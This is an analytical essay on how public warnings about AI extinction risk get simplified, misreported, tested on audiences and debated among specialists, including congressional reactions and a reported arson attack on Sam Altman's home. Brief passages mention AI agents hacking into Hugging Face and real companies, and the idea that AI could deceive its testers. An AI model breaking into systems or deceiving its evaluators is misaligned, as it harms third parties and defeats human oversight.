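Other outlets changed the statement more. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* reported that the group had proclaimed an "extinction crisis", but the quoted phrase isn't in the statement. Headlines also credited different signatories. The Center's headline named "Top AI Scientists", while DW's was *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Both groups had signed, but a reader who hears only about executives has more reason to suspect marketing.

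In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. In the group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common objection, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, especially climate change. Some of these people had surely understood the statement and rejected it. Others may have read "alongside" as "ahead of", although the signatories didn't rank AI above anything and included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The percentages who agreed and disagreed don't show how many people were in each group.

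### Which ideas are safe to simplify?

Also in 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described how a listener can keep only half of an argument. Suppose you want to persuade a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful, and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. Your friend won't care about the danger without first believing that AI could be so powerful, so you start there. But that claim is also easier to grasp, so your friend may take in only that part and decide that their own country had better build AI first.

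Karnofsky distinguishes the *competition frame*, in which what matters is who develops powerful AI first, from the *caution frame*, in which a race could leave everybody worse off, including the winner. He therefore advises against spreading some ideas on their own, such as that powerful AI is coming soon, or that AI is dangerous in some unspecified way. People with a vague or mistaken picture of the danger may also declare it solved too early.

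He would rather people spread these ideas:

- AI could turn on the people who build it.
- AI could deceive its testers, so reassuring results may mislead.
- Developers should demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it.
- Research on alignment deserves admiration.
- Companies may have to act against their commercial interests.
- The world isn't ready.

The idea that AI could turn on its builders probably loses the least when shortened, since even a crude version gives nobody a reason to build AI faster. The point about deception loses more, because "AI lies" sounds like a complaint about chatbots that get facts wrong.

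Karnofsky's method deals with reach and loss of priors together, by choosing ideas that need less background and do less harm when some of that background is lost. His evidence is thin, since he writes that he has seen the pattern several times but gives no examples. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some weak support. It reports on focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. But most of them favoured a binding international agreement, so thinking about competition didn't always lead them to want a race.

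Karnofsky also set a high standard. He wanted listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he preferred repeated contact to viral posts. His essay gave advice on bridging inferential distance, but it may itself have assumed too much knowledge. One reader complained that it sent people to five or ten other essays for background, and that those linked to still more.

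### Keeping the doubt next to the number

Other specialists want to keep their numbers and explain them better, which addresses audience mismatch. Valentine lists four options and the drawback of each.

| What the speaker does | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how weak the basis is | There are no good models, but if forced to choose, I'd say 20% | People quote the 20% alone |
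| Uses words | "A small but serious chance" | The estimate disappears |
| Cites a survey | The median researcher said 5% | It isn't the speaker's own answer |
| Declines to give a number | The risk is far too high, and should be the top policy priority | Listeners learn very little |

Valentine calls these "better than nothing" and cites no tests of them. The research on climate reports suggests that words can also make a small risk sound larger. Citing a survey brings back the confusion between medians and means.

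A caveat might be more likely to survive retelling if the speaker put it in the same clause as the number. "My guess, which nobody can check, is 20%" is harder to quote selectively than a figure with its caveat in a separate sentence. Hubinger put "I personally think" in the same clause as his number, and many reports kept the phrase.

A speaker could also give two numbers, one for the forecast and one for their confidence in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast". This works because the forecaster has a record of past predictions to check, and nobody has such a record for predicting extinction.

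Barrett and colleagues found that numerical confidence was hard to establish even in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One fragment of an argument had seven parts, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They recommend showing confidence to executives in pictures rather than text. That may work for executives, but METR drew wide error bars on its graph and people still repeated the single figure.

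### Corrections

Several people and groups whose statements lost nuance in public have published clarifications. Yudkowsky wrote an addendum about airstrikes, the *AI 2027* team added a note about the year in its title, and METR explained at length what a time horizon isn't. Clarifications give later readers the context that the first audience already had, but they come after the misunderstanding and mostly reach people who look for them. The note on *AI 2027* was about two months old when the Guardian published its headline about the delayed destruction of humanity.

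Clarifications seem to work better when reporters receive them before they finish writing. The BBC included Hubinger's remark that the risk from current models was low. In 2023, Hendrycks emailed CBS MoneyWatch a list of ways AI could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make bioweapons, which gave readers the mechanisms that the 22-word statement had left out. Bova (2023) repeated some of the list in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, but the headline still used the word "terrifying", and Bova followed the statement with "Yikes."

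### Training the people who retell it

Another approach is to give reporters and video makers the missing background so they can pass it on. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to cover AI from established newsrooms. The Frame Fellowship hosted a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on warning their followers about rogue AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

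DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025), in *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies*, make the general case for working with entertainers and hobbyists whom audiences already trust. Only 38% of Americans told Pew in 2022 that they followed the news regularly, and many now come across public issues through these people. Experts have learned to sound detached and stay on message, which audiences may take for evasion. A podcast of one to three hours has room for nuance, but the host will expect the guest to chat about other things too. DiResta and Kleinfeld advise building trust first and bringing in policy later.

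Viewers' trust in a creator lends as much credibility to a mistaken explanation as to an accurate one, so a great deal depends on what the creators learn. The two programmes also have different aims. A newsroom placement can succeed even if the reporter ends up sceptical of extinction warnings, while a fellowship that recruits people to spread a warning has presumably failed if they end up sceptical of it. Viewers who find out who funded the training may discount the video, as many people discount warnings from AI companies.

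Nobody appears to have compared the errors of trained and untrained reporters, though it wouldn't be hard to apply the five-part test to articles by both. The health-news study suggests a limit to how much training can help, since it can't fix a headline that the Center for AI Safety wrote for reporters.

### Nine minutes of video

In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours started AI in Context, a YouTube channel that explains AI risk in long, cinematic videos. The first retells *AI 2027*. Chana Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reports that it drew 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, and cost roughly $160,000 including staff time. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", drew 2.7 million views.

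Viewers watched an average of 29% of the *AI 2027* video. Dividing the total hours watched by the number of views gives a little over nine minutes per view, or about 1,400 words if the narrator speaks at 150 words a minute. Arnold thought that thousands of people could share about five words. The average includes people who left in the first minute, and people who watched the same nine minutes may remember different things. Still, long video seems able to present far more of an argument to a mass audience than a post can.

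Messinger writes that the team lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change behaviour. A commenter on the retrospective argued that the conclusions of *AI 2027* largely restate its authors' intuitions, and asked whether viewers knew this by the end, which a short quiz could have tested.

The makers of the AI in Context channel chose a story because they thought it would hold people who didn't yet trust them. In a discussion under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one reader thought the opposite, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an abstract argument that states its assumptions. Both could be right, because people will watch a story without trusting the narrator but need some trust to accept it as a forecast. After their two successes, Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that they felt they had been "circling around the central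 message". They then made a video about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues the danger directly.

Better measurement would be cheap compared with producing videos. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* says that people in AI safety put very little effort into measuring impact. One of the few proposals to measure understanding came from a Berkeley economics student, who asked for $14,800 on the funding site Manifund, less than a tenth of what the *AI 2027* video cost. The student would hold eight watch parties of ten people each, and trained raters would score transcripts and comments for accuracy and depth of reflection.

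Video may not provoke stronger emotions than other formats. In a preregistered experiment on international relations, *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text and a long text with pictures. The video didn't produce the strongest emotional response. The result may not apply to a professionally filmed documentary, but it is a reason to test video before paying for it.

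### An evening at Harvard

Live events address loss of priors more directly than videos can, because the audience can ask questions. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The last 13 minutes were for audience questions.

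Kestin and Soares reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came to the event, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after it. Respondents chose a range for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average midpoint of these ranges rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

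| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) Newcomers moved most, which makes sense because more of what they heard was new to them. More surprisingly, less familiar people gave higher estimates after the event (a correlation of −0.25 between familiarity and estimate), although familiarity had made no significant difference beforehand. If newcomers had only been catching up with specialists, the groups' estimates should have stayed close together. However, the "experts" were self-rated, and only two of the ten changed their answers.

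Newcomers also became surer of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares suggest that people had gained clarity. An hour with a persuasive speaker could also make people more confident without making them better informed. The survey couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't test what people had learned, for example by asking what Soares had argued or what the best reply was.

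The event clearly shifted opinion in that room, but a general audience might respond quite differently. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed with the 22-word sentence, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The results also cover only about half the audience, and some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

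### Does the wording matter?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested critics' warning that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used phrases such as "how they think", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views. The content seemed to matter more, at least in a single sitting.

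A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and trusted safety testing less, and the evidence for both changes was very strong. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, one of the main fears behind such warnings. A larger group might have shown a change, and the researchers asked different questions about control before and after.

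Hou and colleagues tested comprehension only to decide whose answers to keep. They excluded anyone with fewer than seven correct answers out of nine, which left 815 of 900 people. Their data therefore cover only readers who understood the text reasonably well, whereas most people who see a warning online are not tested on whether they understood it.

Readers' concern can rise even when the text is wrong. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people each read one of four short explainers and say how it had affected them. After about three minutes of reading, 79% reported more concern. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives, there was no comparison group, and results didn't differ significantly between the four texts. Wilson also cites an effect size as proof that reading raised concern, but that statistic measures how much the results differed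 between the texts.

One of Wilson's texts says surveys show that people who know more about AI worry more about catastrophe. This claim fits poorly with Katja Grace's survey and with the Harvard audience before the talk, where familiarity with AI made no clear difference. A reader who believed the claim and became more worried was still counted as a success.

Letting people answer in their own words is a better way to detect misunderstanding than asking them to rate their concern, because people who interpret a warning differently might give the same rating. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) used open-ended answers to study warnings about using chatbots for health information. One participant took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could "pull a real person's medical records". Another concluded that "AI can not be trusted". Many took away that they should verify important information,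 which was closer to the intended message.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about risks that affect people's everyday lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to things that affect them personally. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

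An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

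This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call everything important, but it only ranks the messages against each other. Extinction would come last even if it moved many people, as long as the other themes moved more. Three sentences also can't cover every way of talking about extinction, and the test didn't examine the psychological explanations.

A British trial had a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of the harms tested.

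Warnings about nearer harms, such as those to jobs and children, may work because people already worry about these harms, rather than because the harms are concrete. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), technology students rated their concern about privacy risks at 3.98 when the survey named them directly, but at 3.14 when the same risks appeared in a realistic story about a smart home. Across all risks, the averages were 3.70 when named directly and 3.10 in stories. This suggests that a concrete scene can make a risk harder to notice.

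Both tests of willingness to act came before the summer's hacking incidents, which may have made extinction easier to take seriously. Engagious happened to run focus groups before and after that news. It used *dial tests*, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but didn't convince conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard. Catastrophic risks then seemed plausible to people who would earlier have dismissed them as fearmongering.

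Other changes to the August script included an admission that the subject sounded like Hollywood and the removal of a weak argument about AI making people dumber, so the story can't explain the whole effect. Focus groups are also a poor way to measure its size. But it makes sense that an event persuades people who distrust the executives describing it.

### Is it still the same warning?

A campaigner who replaces "AI may kill everyone" with "AI may take your job" is making a different claim rather than simplifying the first, even if both are accurate. Different events would prove the two claims wrong. If employment stayed high until a superintelligence killed everyone, only the warning about extinction would have been correct.

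Trippenbach and colleagues would probably accept this, because their goal is regulation. They expect anger about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the catastrophic risks. The Engagious groups offer some support, since participants backed six policies, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to convince people about extinction for the public to back measures like these.

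Other measures have less overlap. A voter worried about jobs may be satisfied with retraining and unemployment benefits, and a parent with age limits on chatbots, but none of these measures addresses superintelligence. Support for a costly step such as an international limit on training probably depends more on believing in the danger it is meant to prevent. Transformer reports that AI safety advocates have long feared everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation altogether.

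Transformer replies that worries about job loss and worries about losing control to AI are connected. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their work and decisions, so job loss is an early part of the larger danger. A speaker who explains this connection keeps much of the original warning. But the connection doesn't exist in every scenario, because a system that seized control suddenly might do so before replacing many workers.

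Someone who fears extinction from AI but talks only about its dangers to children can also mislead listeners about why they are speaking, even if every sentence is accurate. If the real reason came out later, it would confirm the suspicion that AI safety groups have a hidden agenda. People who care about both dangers and mention both don't have this problem.

Engagious recommends a sequence that starts with present harms, moves on to Hugging Face and then turns to catastrophe, so the nearer harms introduce the warning instead of replacing it. But the focus groups heard the whole script in one sitting. In the experiments on triclosan, people tended to pass on the parts that matched their own worries, so a listener anxious about work might well tell their family mainly about jobs.

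## Should specialists be blunt, careful or quiet in public?

Specialists who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about how much of that fear to express in public. Some have preferred to raise it only in private meetings. Others would speak publicly but stress how little anyone knows about the timing. Some want their colleagues to say exactly what they believe, and some want to campaign alongside people who worry about AI for different reasons.

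Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and has no idea when. These invented answers to a reporter show how each approach might sound.

| Approach | What the researcher might say |
|---|---|
| Quiet | "I'd rather not comment." (The researcher briefs officials in private.) |
| Careful | "Future AI could threaten humanity. Nobody knows when, and it may be decades away, but preparing will take a long time too." |
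| Blunt | "I think there's a one in ten chance that this kills everyone, and nobody should be building it." |
| Coalition | "You're right to worry about your job. The same companies are building systems they don't know how to control." |

### Saying little

For years, many insiders thought publicity would make the danger worse. According to Transformer, the field worked through closed-door meetings with policymakers, partly because its members feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to fear this, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought concern about AI risk from online forums to the bestseller lists, also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

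That argument was stronger when few people had heard the idea. The companies now race in public, so silence no longer keeps anything secret. It also leaves room for others to speak, as the Centre for Effective Altruism found when it avoided the mass media. Transformer gives the example of industry lobbyists, including a pro-AI political network that has reported raising more than $75 million. The researcher Richard Ngo argues that outsiders can't easily judge the stated motives of people who concentrate on fundraising and back-room deals, because people who only wanted power would do the same.

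### Saying it carefully

In 2023, as chief executives and famous scientists were signing warnings about extinction, some people in the effective altruism movement worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. News coverage made the danger sound urgent, and lay people thought it was only a few years away. If it was 20 years away, by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits from AI, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe. Politicians who had spoken up would look foolish, and people would be harder to rouse again just as the most dangerous period was beginning.

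These worriers still wanted people to speak publicly. They wanted speakers to say that nobody knew when such AI would arrive and that it could easily take more than a decade, but that work had to start early because it might come sooner and preparation would be slow. They also wanted better relations with researchers who study AI's present harms, since those researchers would look right if the next few years brought only those harms.

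Others objected that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the worst danger was decades away, so nobody in 2033 would laugh at people who had worried in 2023. The evidence so far favours this objection, since by autumn 2026 most Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

But the same problem arises whenever a warning includes a date, so specialists have good reason to be careful with dates. Humanity's survival until 2036 would be consistent with Hubinger's estimate, but anyone who remembered his reply as "AI will kill us by 2036" would take it as proof that he had been wrong.

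### Saying it bluntly

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He thinks a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief invites listeners to treat it as shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests' boldest remark was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with the worry that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

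His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he summarises as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law.

Soares drew the opposite lesson. He quotes Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would entrench the biggest technology companies. He thinks they took the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry. He argues that people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't respond by asking for annual reports. He calls a message that combines the two "fishy", since a listener may suspect a hidden motive.

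If he is right, a warning can lose its meaning before anyone retells it. Comparing a news story with the original statement wouldn't reveal the problem, because the speaker had already softened the original.

The example is weaker than the idea, though, because neither quotation mentions the California bill and neither man had a vote on it. The two men may also have understood the argument about extinction and rejected it. Soares concedes that he and the drafter each saw the same events as support for what they already thought.

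He judges courage by the content of a statement rather than its tone. His test is whether the speaker has named the central danger as they see it. A speaker can pass while politely telling a senator that the senator needn't agree, but someone who fears superintelligence and says only that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons fails. One commenter pointed out that a person with a milder view can state it just as confidently. Another warned against treating a contentious belief as obvious, because listeners may then feel unable to ask why anyone holds it.

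### A book with its claim in the title

Soares and Yudkowsky took the blunt approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title fits a condition into six words, so even people who never open the book learn that the deaths depend on someone building something, though not what "it" is. The title also leaves out "could". That wording matches what Soares and Yudkowsky expect, but a researcher who puts the risk at 10% couldn't honestly use it.

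Soares cites the book's advance praise as evidence that people are ready for blunt warnings. The authors approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also tended to respond well.

However, famous strangers seldom replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. People who disliked the book had little reason to endorse it. The praise shows that respected people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, but it isn't evidence of what ordinary readers understood.

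Soares saw a real chance that politicians, journalists and "your neighbor" would take the danger seriously by the end of 2025. In an American survey that October, messages about extinction still came last. The book may have had more effect on politicians. Bernie Sanders met both authors in February 2026, according to Transformer, and was preparing a bill by September, though nobody can say how much the book had to do with it.

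### Finding allies

In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer estimated the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. One sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke that only makes sense if you remember how OpenAI's board explained its brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023.

Transformer argues that the movement can't win much while its members mostly talk to each other, and that it would have to give up some control of its message and work with parents, workers and people who oppose data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, wants "regular people" to explain the subject in their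 own communities.

The commentator Anton Leicht objects that causes that rally a crowd, such as stopping data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Such a movement could also stop calling for action on extinction risk. Supporters of a coalition answer that a cause that ranks so low among the public's worries may need allies to be considered at all.

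Specialists can join a coalition and still follow Soares's advice, and he spoke at the March protest himself. Each group can campaign on its own worry. A specialist who mainly fears extinction goes against the advice only if they adopt another group's message instead of giving their own.

### Does hedging protect a warning or hide it?

The careful and blunt camps are partly talking about different things. Saying that nobody knows when this will happen is an accurate description of the evidence, whereas replacing superintelligence with bioweapons because they sound more respectable changes the subject. Soares objects mainly to that kind of substitution. He also dislikes it when people who think disaster very likely hedge for fear of seeming overconfident to colleagues, but he isn't asking anyone to claim knowledge they lack.

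The two camps do clash when a reporter has room for only one sentence, because careful speakers want it to include the uncertainty and blunt ones want it to include the danger. One solution is to choose a sentence that is true without a hedge. "Companies are trying to build something that could kill everyone, and they don't know how to control it" gives no date that could prove wrong and no percentage that a listener could mistake for a measurement. It conveys less than Hubinger's statement, but people are more likely to repeat it accurately.

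### Can a bad first impression be corrected?

Careful speakers fear that people who dismiss one warning will be harder to reach with the next. A senior House Democrat's comments in September 2026 give this fear some support. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes the lawmaker, who asked for anonymity, as saying that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong, but still supported a special committee on AI and said that Congress needed "a better handle" on the subject. A warning that fails to convince someone of the danger may therefore still win support for action.

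Cruz's impression changed. In early 2025, by Soares's account, Cruz asked Elon Musk about "killer robots annihilating humanity" in a fairly dismissive conversation. In September 2026, Cruz went on the television programme *The View* and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). But AI agents had attacked real companies in the meantime, and those attacks may have done more to change his mind than any explanation. Specialists can't count on events to correct every misunderstanding, and the correction may come too late.

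### Who answers for the crude version?

Arnold wrote about the five-word limit after a dispute over the phrase "EA is talent constrained". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours meant that effective altruism needed certain rare skills more than it needed money. Many readers thought it meant that any reasonably talented person could get a job in the movement, and felt misled when they couldn't. Arnold concluded that communicators should choose ideas that stay useful when only the title or the most striking line survives, and that a community should hold its leading voices to that standard. He also asked readers to check what someone had written before getting angry about it.

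A critic replied that the duty depends on the job. The leader of a mass movement is accountable for whatever the five-word version of the manifesto leads people to do. An intellectual has to get the theory right and explain it clearly to anyone with the time to learn, which is hard enough without also having to foresee how people who won't read the theory might misunderstand it. The critic thought effective altruists and rationalists had tried to do both jobs and noticed too late that they conflict. Arnold agreed that his advice applied more to movements than to small intellectual circles.

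The distinction is useful, but a job title doesn't show which duty applies. Hubinger is a researcher, and in a technical paper he would owe his readers a sound argument. But when he replied on X to a public resignation, he was speaking to anyone who might see the post, which is closer to what a movement leader does.

A specialist's responsibility for a crude version of a warning also depends on how predictable that version was. Hubinger bears some responsibility for people repeating "10%" without knowing that it was a hunch, because he could have guessed that they would. The website that called him a former employee is responsible for that error, since he couldn't have seen it coming.

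### What Congress did after September

By 11 September, three days after Coxon's thread, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes them as still at the stage of having "concepts of a plan". It also reports that a letter urged Johnson, the House speaker, to cancel the coming recess. Johnson didn't plan any broad action on AI before the midterm elections. By 16 September the chance of a law before then had essentially gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

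Some critics thought the warning had made good policy harder. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, blame Coxon's statement for "the most hostile setting for sound public policy: mass panic", and ask why Congress doesn't use existing laws. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon named no project to shut down, released no documents and suggested no legislation. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, but only in passing, so his blunt warning left lawmakers to choose a remedy. Forlini still thinks the post was worthwhile because it made speaking easier for other researchers.

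Many of the proposals lawmakers turned to already existed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, two of the most active senators, pressed for a vote on their existing bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They pointed to events to argue for urgency, writing in a letter that the hacking incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

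The results looked more substantial by December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They think the strongest is the draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast a developer's models improve. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and none of the three proposals is law.

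These bills go far beyond annual safety reports, which is encouraging for Soares, and their detailed rules for testing models don't look like the product of panic. But lawmakers wrote them after both the warnings and the hacking incidents, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two without a comparison case in Congress where only one of them happened.

### "Please shut up"

In late October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that officials and lawmakers had lost patience with the companies' leaders. The message in the full headline is "please shut up", but none of the politicians quoted in the article says that, and not all of their complaints imply that executives should say less.

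| Who complained | What about |
|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Moreno, Republican | Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" |
| Senator John Curtis, Republican | Executives who fail to sell the value of AI to the public |
| Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat | Billionaires who ask the world to accept some bad outcomes |
| An administration official | Anthropic's delay in disclosing safety incidents: "They were hiding the ball" |

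Only Moreno's complaint is clearly about alarming language. The official wanted Anthropic to say more, and sooner. Lawmakers also told Curi that executives switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. A more consistent message, whether blunt or careful, would address that complaint.

The complaints also concern people who sell the technology they warn about. Nobody would expect an academic to promote the product, so the complaints are a poor guide to how Congress would treat an academic who gave the same warning.

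### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas and state prosecutors charged him with offences including two counts of attempted murder. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says he was carrying a document in which he advocated killing AI executives. According to the criminal complaint, the document also discussed "our impending extinction".

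The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and the law presumes him innocent. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). A preliminary hearing was due in August.

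Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn people's anger into political action. The known facts don't establish that. If the allegations are true, the accused accepted the argument about extinction and used it to justify violence, but nobody has shown that a gentler warning or a larger movement would have stopped him. PauseAI, an organised group that campaigns to halt AI development, said he had already joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. The group condemned the attack. The attack took place five months before Coxon's thread, so the September warnings can't have caused it.

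Transformer also observes that decades of stark warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison isn't exact. Climate campaigners rarely say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years, and even a few people acting on that belief could do great harm.

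Speakers do control what they say about how to respond to the danger. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the labs. Sherman regretted the words and said he had meant people would reasonably want to shut AI down. Specialists can be blunt about the danger without remarks like that. A specialist who says that AI may kill everyone can say just as bluntly that the remedy is law, and that an attack on one executive would leave every other company still building AI.
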